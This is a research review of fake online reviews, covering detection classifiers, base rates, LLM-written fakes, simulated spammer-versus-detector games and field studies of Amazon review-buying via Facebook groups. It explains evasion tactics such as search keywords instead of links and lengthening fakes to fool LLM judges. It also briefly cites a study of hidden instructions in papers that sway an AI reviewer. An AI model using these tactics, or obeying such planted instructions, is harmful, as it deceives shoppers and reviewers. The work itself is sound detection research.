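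| Reviews | KL(F‖N) | KL(N‖F) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned hotel fakes | 1.007 | 1.104 | 0.274 |
| Yelp hotels | 2.228 | 0.392 | 0.118 |
| Yelp restaurants | 1.228 | 0.196 | 0.096 |

The commissioned fakes differ from honest reviews about equally in both directions. They overuse many words and underuse many others, which gives a classifier many small clues to combine. On Yelp, the overall difference is less than half as large, and it is greater in one direction than the other. Most words appear about as often in filtered reviews as in other reviews, but a few appear much more often, and 200 words account for 70–75% of the gap between the two KL values. For hotels, the overused words include "us", "price", "feel", "nice" and "deal". Many fake reviews may contain none of these words, which leaves the classifier with few clues.

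Mukherjee and colleagues interpreted the overused words as a sign that Yelp's spammers were trying too hard to sound genuine. But they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the words, and "price" and "stay" are ordinary words in a hotel review. Their explanation for the commissioned fakes is more convincing. Someone paid a dollar to review an unfamiliar hotel has little reason to do it well, while a spammer on Yelp wants the review to remain on the site.

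Reviewers' behaviour was a much better guide than their wording. The researchers used five measures of each reviewer: the most reviews posted in a day, the share of ratings that were favourable, the average review length, how far the ratings strayed from other people's, and the greatest similarity between any two reviews. Three quarters of reviewers with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in one day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three. Behaviour alone gave about 83% accuracy. The researchers credit behaviour with 86% in their conclusion, but that score comes from combining behaviour with word pairs on the restaurant reviews.

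All these scores measure agreement with Yelp's filter. If the filter relies on behaviour, as Mukherjee and colleagues suspected, a classifier that uses behaviour will agree with it even where the filter is wrong. They argued that the labels must be mostly right, because filtered reviews go with abnormal behaviour that genuine customers are unlikely to show. But a filter that wrongly penalised harmless oddities would produce the same correlation. Wrong labels would also make word pairs look weaker than they are. (Yelp reclassifies old reviews, so some of the labels would have been different at another time.)

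Classifiers that detect lies in text more generally have an average accuracy between the two word-pair results. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Classifiers were about five percentage points less accurate on a different data set than on held-out parts of the data set used for training. Accuracy was nearly six points higher when experimenters told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check what they wrote than when the truth was verifiable. The quality of the data affected accuracy more than the use of newer kinds of classifier.

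### Products whose sellers bought reviews

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, got their labels by watching Facebook groups where sellers offered refunds for five-star reviews, rather than from hired writers or a platform's filter. They identified about 1,500 Amazon products with recruited reviews and compared them with 2,714 competing products that often appeared in the same search results. Because the labels apply to products, a classifier trained on them predicts which products have bought reviews but does not identify which of a product's reviews are fake.

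The researchers' main idea was to look at which products share reviewers. In their network, each product is a node, and two products are linked if somebody has reviewed both. For example, if a coffee maker shares four reviewers with a kettle, two with a toaster and one with a lamp, all different people, it is linked to all three products. The researchers then calculated several measures for each product.

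- **Degree** is the total number of reviewers that a product has in common with others. The coffee maker's degree is seven.
- **The clustering coefficient** is the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. The coffee maker has three such pairs. If the kettle and the toaster have a reviewer in common but the other two pairs do not, its coefficient is 1/3.
- **Eigenvector centrality** is high for products with links to other products that score highly. In its standard form, each product's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, or x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j A_ij x_j, where A_ij is 1 if products i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A.

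They also used PageRank, which resembles eigenvector centrality but gives less weight to a neighbour that has many links of its own.

Products with bought reviews stand out because their sellers recruit reviewers from the same small pool. For example, if two products each get 50 reviewers at random from a pool of 5,000, they will share 0.5 reviewers on average. If each product's 50 reviewers come from five million ordinary customers, the average is 0.0005.

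He et al. trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest. The true positive rate is the share of review buyers that a classifier flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other products that it does not flag.

| Features | AUC | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | .890 | .821 | .797 | .839 |
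| Metadata (ratings, timing, helpful votes and so on) | .874 | .811 | .748 | .858 |
| Text | .857 | .770 | .559 | .929 |
| Images | .592 | .599 | .343 | .792 |
| All | .932 | .860 | .832 | .881 |

The network features did best, but metadata came close. Text did better than one might expect from the Yelp results, perhaps because the classifier could use all of a product's reviews together. The clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, without other features, reached an AUC of .879.

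Network features cost sellers more to fake, which is a better argument for using them than their small lead in accuracy. A seller can ask reviewers to change their wording, add a photo or wait a week for almost nothing. To look ordinary in the network, the seller needs reviewers who haven't worked for other sellers, and the Facebook groups have a limited number of them. In the example above, the pool would have to grow a thousandfold before the products shared as few reviewers as honest ones do. Strategic classification draws the same distinction between review length, which anyone can change cheaply, and purchases, which cost money. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) also treats network features as harder to forge.

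The argument is plausible, but the test doesn't confirm it, because the training and test products came from the same sample and sellers had no chance to respond to the classifier. He and colleagues acknowledged that platforms may already use similar methods. If so, the sellers in their study had found ways to keep operating despite them.

### What a flag is worth when few products cheat

Even at 82% accuracy, the share of flagged products that really have bought reviews depends heavily on how many products have them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products have bought reviews. With a true positive rate of .797, the network classifier flags about 80 of them. With a true negative rate of .839, it also flags 16.1% of the other 900, or about 145. Only about 35% of the flagged products have bought reviews. If just 10 of the 1,000 products have them, the classifier flags eight of those and 159 others, and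 the share falls to about 5%.

The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the products in the test set had sellers who bought fake reviews, which is far more than one would expect on most of Amazon. The same calculation for other features gives the following shares.

| Features | Guilty share of flagged products if 43% cheat | If 10% cheat | If 1% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 79% | 35% | 5% |
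| Text | 86% | 47% | 7% |
| All | 84% | 44% | 7% |

The classifier that uses text features misses nearly half of the cheating sellers, but its flags are more reliable than those of the one that uses network features because it wrongly flags fewer honest sellers. He et al. recommended network features to platforms that want to avoid false positives, on the grounds that these features had the highest true positive rate. However, false positives depend on the true negative rate, which was higher for both text and metadata features.

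Loconte and colleagues found a similar problem in research on lies. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, while always choosing the larger class would have been 90% accurate.

A platform can use a stricter cutoff and accept that it will catch fewer cheats. If 10% of products cheat and the platform catches 80% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 1% of honest products if it wants nine in ten of its flags to be right. It can also look only at the most suspicious cases. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) ranked bursts of reviews using only public data. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87 were for products that the researchers had independently seen in Facebook broker groups. The method also recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had observed, although that figure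 doesn't measure how many honest reviewers it would accuse.

Some evidence suggests that false positives are rarer outside the test set. He and colleagues also analysed Amazon's home and kitchen category, with about 65,000 products, and sorted the products into 20 clusters without using labels. Two clusters, which together held 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those that the all-features classifier flagged, so the classifier flagged at most about 5% of the category. At the error rate from the test, it would have wrongly flagged about 12% of the honest products. The honest products in the test were close competitors of products with bought reviews and may have been unusually hard to tell apart from them. But nobody knew which products in the wider category had bought reviews, and the classifier relied partly on the same network features that had formed the clusters.

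Because some flags will be wrong, He and colleagues suggested that Amazon make suspected products less visible instead of banning their sellers. They pointed out that bans would also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors.

### Reviews written by language models

Language models have made fake reviews much easier to write. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of whether people or other language models can recognise these fakes. The researchers first measured real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged about 30 words and often contained a misspelling. They then told OpenAI's o1 model to imitate those reviews, including an average of five mistakes per ten reviews. The test contained 25 of o1's reviews and 25 real ones.

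In the first study, 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews and got 50.8% right. They called 35.8% of the machine-written reviews and 34.2% of the real ones fake, so their judgments barely distinguished the two. Their average confidence was 67%, and the more confident participants were no more accurate. Younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose a little during the test and levelled off at around 51.5%.

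The second study gave the same reviews to seven of the best language models available in early 2025. Each model judged each review three times. None was more than 50% accurate, and together they caught only 9% of the fakes, with an average confidence of 86%. Grok-3 called every review real. The o1 model caught about 1% of the fakes, all of which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31%, but it also called most of the real reviews fake.

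In the third study, Meng and colleagues looked for the cues behind these judgments. People distrusted high ratings, so they tended to judge glowing fakes correctly and glowing real reviews incorrectly. The correlation between a review's star rating and the share of people who judged it correctly was −0.72 for real reviews and +0.75 for fakes. Meng and colleagues called this a "scepticism bias". It applied to enthusiastic reviews in particular, as people still accepted about 65% of all the reviews as real.

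The language models had the opposite bias, a "veracity bias" towards accepting reviews as real, and it was strongest for long reviews. Their accuracy rose with length on real reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and fell with length on fakes (−0.47). Someone who knew this could get a fake review past these models by making it longer, or past people by making it a lukewarm four-star review with a typo.

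The claim in the paper's subtitle that fake reviews are "indistinguishable to humans and machines" is too broad. The test used only 50 reviews, one model to write the fakes and one prompt for the judges. It included no detector trained for the task, although Meng and colleagues cite an experiment by Salminen and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model did well at spotting machine-written reviews that people missed. Some of the "real" reviews, which came from Amazon, may also have been fake.

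The result for language models is also out of date. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. GPT-4o scored 50% in the earlier study, so the two tests gave roughly similar results for the older generation. The best new models match Pangram, a commercial detector trained for this purpose. Out of 9,687 texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none as AI-written and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one.

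It isn't clear how much of this improvement carries over to shopping sites. The larger collection consisted of texts such as peer reviews, essays, news and fiction, which averaged 751 words, while the real Amazon reviews in the 2025 test averaged 36. Detection generally gets easier as texts get longer, and a comment such as "Works great, fast delivery" may contain too little evidence for any detector.

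Text that an AI has polished is also hard to classify. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy at recognising AI prose fell to 81% when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found the same weakness in trained detectors. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero caught 98.3% and 95.8% of academic peer reviews written entirely by AI, but all the detectors did poorly on reviews that a person had written and an AI had polished.

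If Tripadvisor's Becky Foley is right that most AI-written reviews on the site come from real travellers, even a perfect detector of AI text would flag many honest reviewers. It would also let through a recruited review that a customer typed by hand.

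## Simulated contests between spammers and detectors

A fixed test set contains fakes written before the classifier existed. Once a platform uses the classifier, spammers can look for fakes that it misses, and the classifier's test score may no longer be a good measure of how well it works. Researchers have simulated this response, usually by adding computer-generated fakes to real reviews and running published detectors on the mixture.

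### Machine-written restaurant reviews

In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues trained a neural network on 617,000 five-star Yelp restaurant reviews. The network learned to predict each character from the ones before it, which let it write new reviews. A second program then swapped the food words to suit the target restaurant. At the time, human writers on one forum charged about $20 per fake Yelp review.

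The researchers first tried a conventional detector on these fakes. They had trained it on 77 features of wording and style to separate the reviews that Yelp's filter hid from those Yelp published. It caught 58% of the hardest machine-written reviews, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written. Since fakes made up about 12% of the collection, the detector must also have flagged roughly 35% of the genuine reviews. A plagiarism checker didn't help either, because at a setting that cleared 95% of genuine reviews, it cleared 96% of the machine-written ones.

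Human readers did somewhat better. They saw 20 reviews of a restaurant, up to five of them machine-written, and marked the ones they thought were fake. At the generator's most convincing setting, they caught 16% of the fakes, and 41% of the reviews they marked were fake. That implies they marked only about 3% of the real reviews, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. When Meng and colleagues ran their test with a modern language model, that ability had almost disappeared. In a second survey by Yao and colleagues, readers rated the usefulness of fakes they believed were real at 3.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.28 for real reviews.

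The defence relied on traces that the generator left. A network of limited size can't store everything about the reviews it learned from, so its output differs slightly from human writing in which characters tend to follow which. Yao and colleagues trained one network on machine-written reviews and another on real ones. For each character in a new review, they calculated

log (probability from the machine-trained network / probability from the human-trained network)

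and flagged the review if the average was above zero. If the two networks give a letter probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, that letter adds only 0.18 to the total, but a review has hundreds of characters.

With 120,000 examples of each kind, this detector reached an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 on the hardest fakes. A classifier using the 77 conventional features reached 0.55 with the same training data. With only 1,000 machine-written examples, the new detector still reached 0.80. An attacker could use a bigger network, but doubling its size from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered the detector's score by only 2.7% and made training take more than five times as long. The platform could easily respond by requiring reviews to be at least 300 characters long, which raised the score from 0.80 to 0.86 and cancelled the attacker's gain from an earlier doubling.

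The argument about rising costs made sense when spammers had to train their own generators, but they can now use large models that other people have paid to train. The defence also needs samples from the attacker's generator, and *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models appear too quickly for anyone to collect sample reviews from all of them.

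### Hiding a campaign from behavioural signals

Spammers also leave traces in the timing and star ratings of their reviews. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, simulated spammers who plan their reviews with those traces in mind. The study's detectors divide a product's history into weeks on Amazon or months on Yelp. In each period, they look for signs such as a jump in the number of reviews or the average rating, or a mix of star ratings unlike the product's past mix.

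The simulated spammer picks some of these signals to evade. A program then searches for a batch of ratings that raises the average while keeping each chosen signal below the 80th percentile of its past values. If it finds none, the spammer posts nothing in that period.

Spammers gain less when they evade more signals. As in the Fake Reviews Game, fakes that exactly match a product's usual mix of stars can't move its average. Ge and colleagues found this trade-off in data on 383 Amazon products and 327 Yelp restaurants. Attacks that ignored the mix of stars were possible in more than 70% of periods and raised ratings effectively. Attacks that also imitated the usual mix had to include some negative reviews, were possible less often and gained little per review. Only nine combinations of signals were worth evading.

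The researchers then generated all nine kinds of attack and trained one simple classifier on them to recognise attacked periods. Developers also use this approach to harden reward models. When each period faced one of the nine attacks at random, the classifier had an AUC of 0.93 on Amazon and 0.80 on Yelp, compared with 0.91 and 0.77 for the best of nine fixed defences. Its AUC was only 0.74 on Amazon and 0.71 on Yelp against the attack most dangerous for the defender, which limited both the number of reviews and the change in the average.

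Ge and colleagues concluded that pooling the attacks was the best way to use them, but the Yelp results are less clear. Training a separate classifier on each kind of attack and using the highest of their scores worked better than pooling against each of the four attacks that promoted products most effectively.

More seriously, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise conditions in which fakes are hard to hide. A period counted as attacked if the program found a way to hide fakes in it and as clean otherwise, so the clean periods were the ones with those conditions. The contest also ended after one round. The researchers argued from the classifier's weights that a spammer who read their paper would struggle to evade the classifier, but they reported no test in which spammers planned against the retrained version.

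### A contest scored in revenue

Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, let both sides keep adjusting and changed what they were playing for. Detection tests usually count the fakes that a detector catches. A spammer cares about what the remaining fakes do for the client's revenue, and some fakes do much more than others. Yelp gives "elite" status to some frequent reviewers, whose ratings earlier research had linked more strongly to restaurants' revenue. Using estimates from that research, Dou and colleagues defined

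practical effect = 0.035 × rise in average rating + 0.036 × rise in average elite rating

on a scale where a restaurant's baseline revenue is 1. Only fakes that survive detection count towards the rises.

Suppose a restaurant has 100 reviews averaging 4.0 stars, including four elite reviews with the same average, and a spammer posts 15 fake five-star reviews.

| Accounts that post the fakes | Fakes caught | Practical effect |
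|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 15 | 0.0046 |
| Elite | 0 of 15 | 0.0330 |
| Elite | 14 of 15 | 0.0075 |

A detector that catches 14 of the 15 elite fakes has a recall of 93%, but the spammer gains more against it than against a detector that misses every fake from ordinary accounts.

In the game, called Nash-Detect, the spammer has five strategies. Three use the elite accounts that a particular kind of detector rates least suspicious. Another picks elite accounts at random, and the last opens a new account for every review. The defender has five published detectors. Fraudar looks for groups of accounts that densely review the same businesses, fBox looks for small suspicious patterns of links, and Prior scores reviewers' behaviour. SpEagle and GANG spread suspicion from one account to others through the network. Each side starts with equal weights on its five options. The game runs for 50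 rounds, each with the same steps.

1. For each target restaurant, the spammer draws a strategy according to the current weights and posts five-star fakes.
2. Every detector scores every review. The defender combines the scores using its own weights and removes the fakes it finds among the most suspicious 1% of reviews.
3. The program calculates the practical effect of the fakes that remain.
4. The spammer shifts weight towards strategies that produced larger gains than average.
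5. The program assigns each missed fake a share of the practical effect, and the defender adjusts its weights so that the costliest misses would have looked more suspicious.

If p stands for the spammer's weights and q for the defender's, the game is

min over q, max over p, of Σ max(0, practical effect)

with the sum running over the target restaurants. The defender wants the mix of detectors that does least badly against the worst mix of attacks. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own weights.

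Dou and colleagues ran the game on three sets of Yelp reviews.

| Dataset | Accounts | Businesses | Reviews | Elite accounts the spammer controls | Targets | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 38,063 | 201 | 67,395 | 100 | 30 | 450 |
| YelpNYC | 160,225 | 923 | 359,052 | 400 | 120 | 1,800 |
| YelpZip | 260,277 | 5,044 | 608,598 | 700 | 600 | 9,000 |

They had removed the accounts that the original datasets labelled as spammers, so only the reviews they added counted as fake. This avoids scoring detectors against Yelp's filter, though any older fakes that the filter had missed still counted as honest. The datasets didn't record elite status, so they treated any account with more than ten reviews as elite.

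Before training the defender, the researchers tried each attack against each detector. These are the practical effects on YelpChi.

| Attack | Against Fraudar | Against the other four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Elite accounts, avoiding detectors that combine behaviour and links | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Elite accounts, avoiding behavioural detectors | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite accounts, avoiding dense groups | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
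| Elite accounts at random | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| A new account for every review | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

Only Fraudar made much difference to the elite attacks, and a spammer who knew about it could still choose an elite attack that it barely affected. For the other four detectors, recall against a mixture of attacks could rise from 0 to 80% while the attacks' practical effect hardly fell.

The gap between elite and new accounts is suspiciously large. If these figures are totals over the 30 restaurants, the elite attacks gained about 0.16 per restaurant and the new accounts about 0.02. Under the formula, the average elite rating would have to rise by about four stars to produce that difference, which is the full distance from one star to five. The calculation probably set the elite average to zero for restaurants with no elite reviews, so a first fake five-star review from an elite account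 counted as a rise of five stars. Correcting this would probably shrink the eightfold difference, but elite fakes would still matter more.

Dou and colleagues then tested the trained mix of detectors on the same restaurants, with newly chosen spam accounts and all five attacks equally likely. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, the mix limited the spam's practical effect better than any single detector or an equally weighted mix. On YelpZip, Fraudar alone did better. More of the spammer's accounts there had over 100 reviews, and the dense links of these accounts made them easy for Fraudar to find.

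In this work, "robust" means only that the practical effect of any mixture of the five attacks should stay below the worst a spammer could achieve against a single known detector. Dou and colleagues acknowledged that this implies nothing about a sixth attack. They repeated the game with one attack removed, but that isn't the same as training on four attacks and testing on the fifth.

Fake reviews don't always differ much in influence. *TH-GNN* (2026) tested detectors on fake profiles that attackers, including language-model agents, add to product recommendation systems. Recommendations improved as detection improved, and the strongest detector gave the best recommendations in all 20 combinations of dataset and attack. Detection accuracy may be a good guide to recommendation quality there because each fake profile does about the same amount of harm.

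### Attacks on the links between reviews

Many newer detectors are graph neural networks, which classify a review partly by the reviews linked to it, such as those with the same author or product. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) simulates a gang that adds new reviews around its existing fakes to make them look honest. The attacker can see the network of reviews and some of the labels, but not the detector, so it practises on a simpler model. On a version of YelpChi, the share of the gang's fakes that each detector missed changed as follows.

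| Detector | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 30% | 56% |
| PC-GNN | 59% | 94% |
| GAGA | 28% | 30% |

Secrecy seems to have helped GAGA, which missed 38% when the attacker practised on GAGA itself. It did not save the other two.

These labels come from Yelp's filter, so a "missed fake" is a review that Yelp hid and the detector accepted. The attack also generates numerical descriptions of the new reviews, not the reviews themselves. Ge and colleagues had warned that such descriptions often don't correspond to any review a spammer could post.

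Choi and colleagues limited how many reviews and links the gang could add, but did not set different prices for different kinds of link. Those prices matter because He and colleagues had recommended network features as expensive to fake. In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) gave each kind of link its own price and the attacker a budget. They compared detectors that use links with similar detectors that ignore them. The table shows the AUC on YelpChi of three detectors built from decision trees.

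| Detector | No attack | Links through a shared author are cheap | Links through a shared author are expensive, budget ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores links | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Uses links | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.924 |
| Uses links, trained against attacks | 0.962 | 0.919 | 0.944 |

Links improve detection when nobody manipulates them, but a detector that uses them does worse than guessing when an important kind of link is easy to manipulate. Training against attacks recovers most of the lost performance, though ignoring the links is still safer in that case. Across six networks, detectors trained on unmanipulated links did worse than their counterparts without links in 58 of 90 settings.

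Isolated reviews explain much of this weakness. In YelpChi, 82% of the fakes have no link to another review by the same author. The first such link that a spammer adds therefore provides all the detector's information from that source, whereas a tenth link would provide only a tenth of it. Platforms could ignore a kind of link until a review has several of them. They could also make one kind of link harder to fake, but this helps only if the attack that needs the smallest budget depends on that kind. In tests with a simpler detector, making one kind of link impossible to manipulate left the attacker's required budget unchanged 85% of the time.

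The comparison favours detectors that ignore links, because the simulated attacker could change only links. The prices are also assumptions, and Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim warned against reading the results as estimates of how vulnerable any real platform is. I still find this the most useful of the graph studies, because it shows that a platform could work out whether to trust an established account's links if it knew what such an account costs to obtain.

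### What a more realistic contest would need

The attackers in Nash-Detect can change how often they use each strategy, but they can't invent new ones. Researchers in neighbouring fields have given attackers more freedom. *RADAR* (2026) has a fake-news generator and a detector adapt to each other over five rounds, with 500 fake articles in each. A comparison detector trains on the same number of articles from a generator that never adapts. The final test includes an outside attacker that was absent from training. *SafeReview* (2026) also trains both an attacker that hides instructions in academic papers and an AI reviewer that tries to ignore those instructions when grading the papers.

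A similar contest for shopping sites could let the attacker adapt wording, timing, ratings and accounts together, but the attacker could still take only the actions that the designers had programmed. None of the review simulations above includes a seller who gives up on fake accounts and secretly refunds real customers, although sellers on Amazon have done this.

Nash-Detect also makes spamming easier than it is in practice. The spammer gets 100 or more established accounts for free, and the researchers chose the ones that Prior rated least suspicious. Every round starts with the same reviews and accounts, so the spammer never loses an account by getting caught. It also learns the exact practical effect of each attack immediately, while a real spammer mostly sees which reviews stay up. A better simulation would charge for accounts and purchases, permanently remove accounts that are caught,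 and give the attacker slower, less precise feedback.

Dou and colleagues also helped the defender by assuming that human inspectors would check the most suspicious 1% of reviews and never delete a genuine one, so false positives carried no penalty. On YelpChi, the inspectors would read about 680 reviews to look for 450 fakes. Penalizing the defender for inspectors' time and for every honest review it hides would discourage it from flagging everything unusual.

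Even then, the researchers would have invented the fakes themselves. A stronger final test would use products whose sellers were seen buying reviews, as in the work of He and colleagues, and would keep those products out of the training data for both the spammer and the detector.

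## Field studies of who buys fake reviews and what they gain

To learn what real sellers gain from fake reviews, researchers have to catch them buying some. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, did this by sending research assistants into the Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers. They then followed about 1,500 of the products on Amazon before, during and after the purchases. (The network detector described earlier uses the same data.)

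### The Facebook market for recruited reviews

Anyone could find the groups by typing "Amazon Review" into Facebook's search box. From late March to October 2020, the researchers checked the top 30 search results every day and found about 23 groups that were recruiting fake reviewers. On average, a group had 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. That is about 13,000 requests a day in total, but the true number was smaller because the same sellers and reviewers appeared in several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared. In October 2026, Osborne described the trade as still operating in plain sight.

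A typical deal went as follows.

1. The seller posted a picture of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after pp", meaning PayPal.
2. An interested member sent a private message. The seller replied with search keywords instead of a link, to avoid Amazon's detection software, and the reviewer found the product by its title or photo.
3. The reviewer bought the product, ideally waited ten days, and posted five stars. Sellers encouraged long reviews with photos or videos.
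4. The seller refunded the price through PayPal, and most also covered the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States who had already written reviews on Amazon. Some sellers worked through agents. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) surveyed 36 agents and 38 paid reviewers about how they operate and avoid detection.

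These arrangements defeat most simple checks because the accounts and purchases are real. Among the reviews that Amazon later deleted from these products, 98% had the "Verified Purchase" label, compared with 96% of those it left up. The deleted reviews were also about a fifth longer and had nearly twice as many photos. A filter that treated any of these features as a sign of a genuine review would have favoured the reviews Amazon deleted.

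### Who buys, and what a review costs

Between October 2019 and June 2020, the research assistants scrolled through the groups and picked posts without regard to the type of product. They used the seller's keywords to find each product on Amazon, and recorded the dates when the seller first and last asked for reviews. The median campaign lasted six days, but some ran for months, which raised the average to 23 days. For comparison, the researchers also tracked reviews of the 2,714 competitors used in the detector tests.

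Most products whose sellers bought fake reviews already had reviews, and those reviews were not terrible. The table compares these products, at the time of their first observed request, with a broader set of about 200,000 products from the same searches.

| Median | Products with recruited reviews | Products in the same searches |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed rating | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
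| Age | 156 days | 466 days |
| Price | $24 | $21 |

The 1,500 products ranged from humidifiers to teeth whiteners, and almost none came from a well-known brand. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. The researchers found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products had sellers in China. Established brands may avoid fake reviews, or they may buy them through more private channels that this sampling would miss. The high ratings are also hard to interpret because earlier, unobserved campaigns could have produced them.

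A recruited review costs less than it seems to, because the reviewer's purchase is also a sale. Take a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller repays the reviewer about $27.37, including sales tax and PayPal's fee, and receives $23 from Amazon after an 8% commission. With the $15 for the product itself, the review costs about $19.37. An honest sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 honest sales. He and colleagues derived the general formula. If λ is the gross margin, meaning the share of the price left after production costs, then without an extra commission

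break-even sales = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

At a margin of 63%, the seller needs only one extra sale to break even on a fake review. If the $25 product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. He et al. assumed that a product that costs less to make is worse, which would mean that sellers of worse products gain more from each fake review. However, the formula leaves out penalties and the possibility that a fake review brings more sales to a better product.

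### What happened to ratings, sales and search position

Once sellers began recruiting, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Average sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Amazon publishes only a sales rank, in which 1 is the best seller, so the researchers estimated most of the unit sales from it. The next table gives the changes after adjusting for differences between products and between calendar weeks.

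| Outcome | First two weeks of recruiting | Next two weeks or so |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (could be chance) |
| New reviews a week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales rank (lower is better) | −23% | −22% |
| Search position (lower is better) | −34% | −35% |
| Share of products with a sponsored listing | +4 points | +6 points |

The improvement in ratings faded within weeks, but search position hardly worsened in the two months after the last Facebook post. Sales, by contrast, peaked in the week of that post and then fell. A seller could therefore stop paying for reviews and keep the better search position for some time.

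The sales figures are hard to interpret because every recruited reviewer buys the product. These products had averaged about six reviews a week, so a near-doubling means about five more, compared with four extra units sold. The two averages don't cover exactly the same products, but paid reviewers could account for much of the early rise in sales, and their departure could account for part of the later fall. He and colleagues acknowledged that the rise includes both paid and honest purchases.

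Sales had typically been falling for several weeks before a campaign, so some recovery might have come anyway. Sellers also cut their prices slightly and bought more advertising at the same time. These before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of fake reviews from everything else a seller did to revive a product.

### A purge that worked as an experiment

In mid-March 2020, Amazon briefly deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers got little for their money because the reviews didn't last. These sellers had made the same decision as others in the sample but at an unlucky time, which made them a natural control group. He et al. put 74 products in this group, all with a first Facebook post between two weeks before and one week after the middle of the purge. The other 1,307 products formed the treated group.

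The method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much each group's sales rank changed after recruiting began and subtracts the control group's change from the treated group's. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

log(sales rank) = product effect + week effect + b × After + d × (After × Treated)

where After is 1 once recruiting has begun and Treated is 1 for products outside the purge period. The product effect absorbs lasting differences between products, and the week effect absorbs anything that moved the whole market in a given week. The coefficient b measures the change in the control group, and d measures how much the treated group's change differed from it.

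The estimates were b = 0.198 and d = −0.375. The unlucky products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, which fits the decline in sales that came before most campaigns. The treated products' rank was about 31% lower, meaning better, than the unlucky products' rank. (The 2021 draft of the paper gives this difference as 45.5%, which is how much higher the unlucky products' rank was than the treated products'.) Given the standard error, the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 45%.

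Several checks support the design. The number of reviews grew about 10% more in the treated group, while the control group had no clear increase, so the purge largely stopped the control group's sellers from getting the reviews they had paid for. Prices, coupons and advertising did not change detectably differently between the two groups. The effect disappeared when the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later.

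The control group was small, though, and its products were older and averaged 235 reviews, compared with 110 in the treated group. He and colleagues reduced these differences by matching similar products. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic restrictions in the United States. The week effects remove shocks that affected all products equally, but not one that affected these 74 more.

Part of the purge's measured effect may also come from missing purchases rather than missing reviews. The deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers, and if those people stopped taking jobs, the unlucky sellers lost paid purchases as well as reviews.

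Sherry He and colleagues concluded that buying reviews is profitable. This is likely true for sellers with large margins, who need only one or two honest sales to cover the cost of each fake review, but a change in sales rank doesn't convert directly into a number of honest sales. The study's design also doesn't provide causal estimates of the effect on search position or on ratings after the campaigns ended.

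### What honest buyers wrote afterwards

After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of new reviews with one star rose by about 70%. Average ratings ended up lower than when the campaigns began. Customers seem to have corrected the inflated ratings, but only after buying the products.

Part of that 70% rise would occur even if honest buyers' opinions stayed the same, because recruited reviews stop diluting the one-star reviews when the campaign ends. Suppose honest buyers give one star 16% of the time, and recruited reviews, none of them one-star, make up 40% of new reviews during a campaign. One-star reviews will rise from 9.6% of new reviews during the campaign to 16% after it, an increase of 67%.

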